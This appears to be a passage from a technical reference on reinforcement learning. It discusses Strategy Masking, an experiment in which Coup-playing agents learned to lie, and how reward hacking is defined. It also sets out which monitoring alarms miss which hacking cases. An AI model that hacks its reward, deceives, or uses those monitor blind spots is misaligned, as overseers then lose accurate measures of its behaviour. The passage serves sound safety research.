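MCVL can't correct a bad reward learned from the start. In the boat race, if the reward model already gives reward for power-ups, MCVL allows the circling. The seed data for the grid worlds came from special versions without the exploit. For the robot tasks, data from random actions were enough. The main experiments scored policies with the true dynamics or, in Tomato Watering, a specially supplied model. A learned model was tested only in Box Moving, where it worked equally well. Detection became less consistent after a purely visual change, from one supervisor to ten. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with TD3.

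### Masking parts of the reward

Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, put the mask on the reward and leave the actions available. They split the reward into K components and train a separate Q-value for each. A list of weights m₁, …, m_K then combines them, and the agent takes the action with the highest

m₁Q₁(s, a) + … + m_K Q_K(s, a).

A weight of zero makes the agent ignore a component, and a negative weight makes it avoid what the component rewards. In training, the update target for every component uses the next action with the highest weighted sum.

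The researchers tested this in Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. Agents received a reward of 10 for winning and 1 each for lying successfully, challenging successfully and provoking a mistaken challenge. An agent trained with weight only on winning still learned to lie. They then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 without retraining and ran 5,000 games at each setting. Negative weights reduced lying to almost nothing with little effect on the win rate. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often.

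The convergence theorem covers finite tables with fixed, bounded weights and the usual conditions on learning rates. Under these conditions, the weighted sum converges to the optimal Q-values for the weighted reward, as ordinary Q-learning on that reward would. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover components with a weight of zero. Their main experiment relies on one, because the weight on lying was zero in training and changed only afterwards.

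Penalizing a learned lying component can lead an agent to lie. Suppose an honest move and a lie are equally good for winning. Under its training policy, the agent would tell three successful lies after the honest move, so that move's lying component is 3. The lie ends the game at once, so its component is 1. With a weight of −1, the agent subtracts 3 from the honest move's value and 1 from the lie's, and chooses to lie. Yet under the new weights it might tell no lies after the honest move. The component predicts behaviour under the training policy, much as Q-values learned without a safety mask predict the returns of an unmasked agent.

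Lying in Coup still fell sharply despite this, but a builder should repeat the three-number test whenever the weights change. The component must also measure the intended behaviour. Here it rewards only successful lies, so a negative weight does not directly penalise failed ones. The formulas also maximise over one fixed list of actions, so a task where the available actions change still needs an action mask.

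### Is exploiting a value function reward hacking?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among its examples of reward hacking an offline agent that chooses unsupported actions because its value function extrapolates badly. This reference calls that overestimation. The wider usage has a serious mathematical argument in its favour, because any table of Q-values is exactly right for some reward function:

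r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′, a′) ]

If the network's value for a side street is 7 and the journey ends there with a reward of 2, then r_Q for that street is 7. An agent that takes the street raises its return under r_Q but lowers its return under the recorded reward, which looks like reward hacking.

Work on language models makes the boundary between overestimation and reward hacking even less clear. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a decision based on a misspecified model, in which optimisation turns estimation error into a large loss.

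*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* distinguishes reward hacking from a related error it calls "model exploitation". In both, two ways of valuing policies rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Reward hacking involves two reward functions in the same environment, whereas model exploitation involves two models of the environment under the same reward. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking with a suitably constructed second reward, but that some cases of reward hacking cannot be rewritten as model exploitation.

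These constructions are useful for proofs but less useful for fixing an agent. Nobody chose r_Q as an objective, and it changes with every update. More data can correct an overestimated value for a side street but not a reward that favours running red lights, so the narrower usage is better for deciding how to fix the agent.

The choice between the terms "overestimation" and "reward hacking" also affects monitoring. An alarm triggered by a high proxy return and a low true return will not detect a case where the predicted return is 12 but the realised proxy return and true return are both 7. Comparing predicted and realised proxy returns detects that case without any measure of the true objective, but it does not detect a case where both are 12 and the true return is 3.

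The wider definition of reward hacking makes reported rates harder to interpret. Suppose a log contains 100 failures: 80 overrated side streets and 20 red-light runs. A more cautious learner prevents 72 of the side-street failures and none of the others. Under the wider definition, reward hacking has fallen by 72%, although the agent runs as many red lights as before. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate. Publishing all three returns, along with those of the reference policy, lets readers apply either definition.
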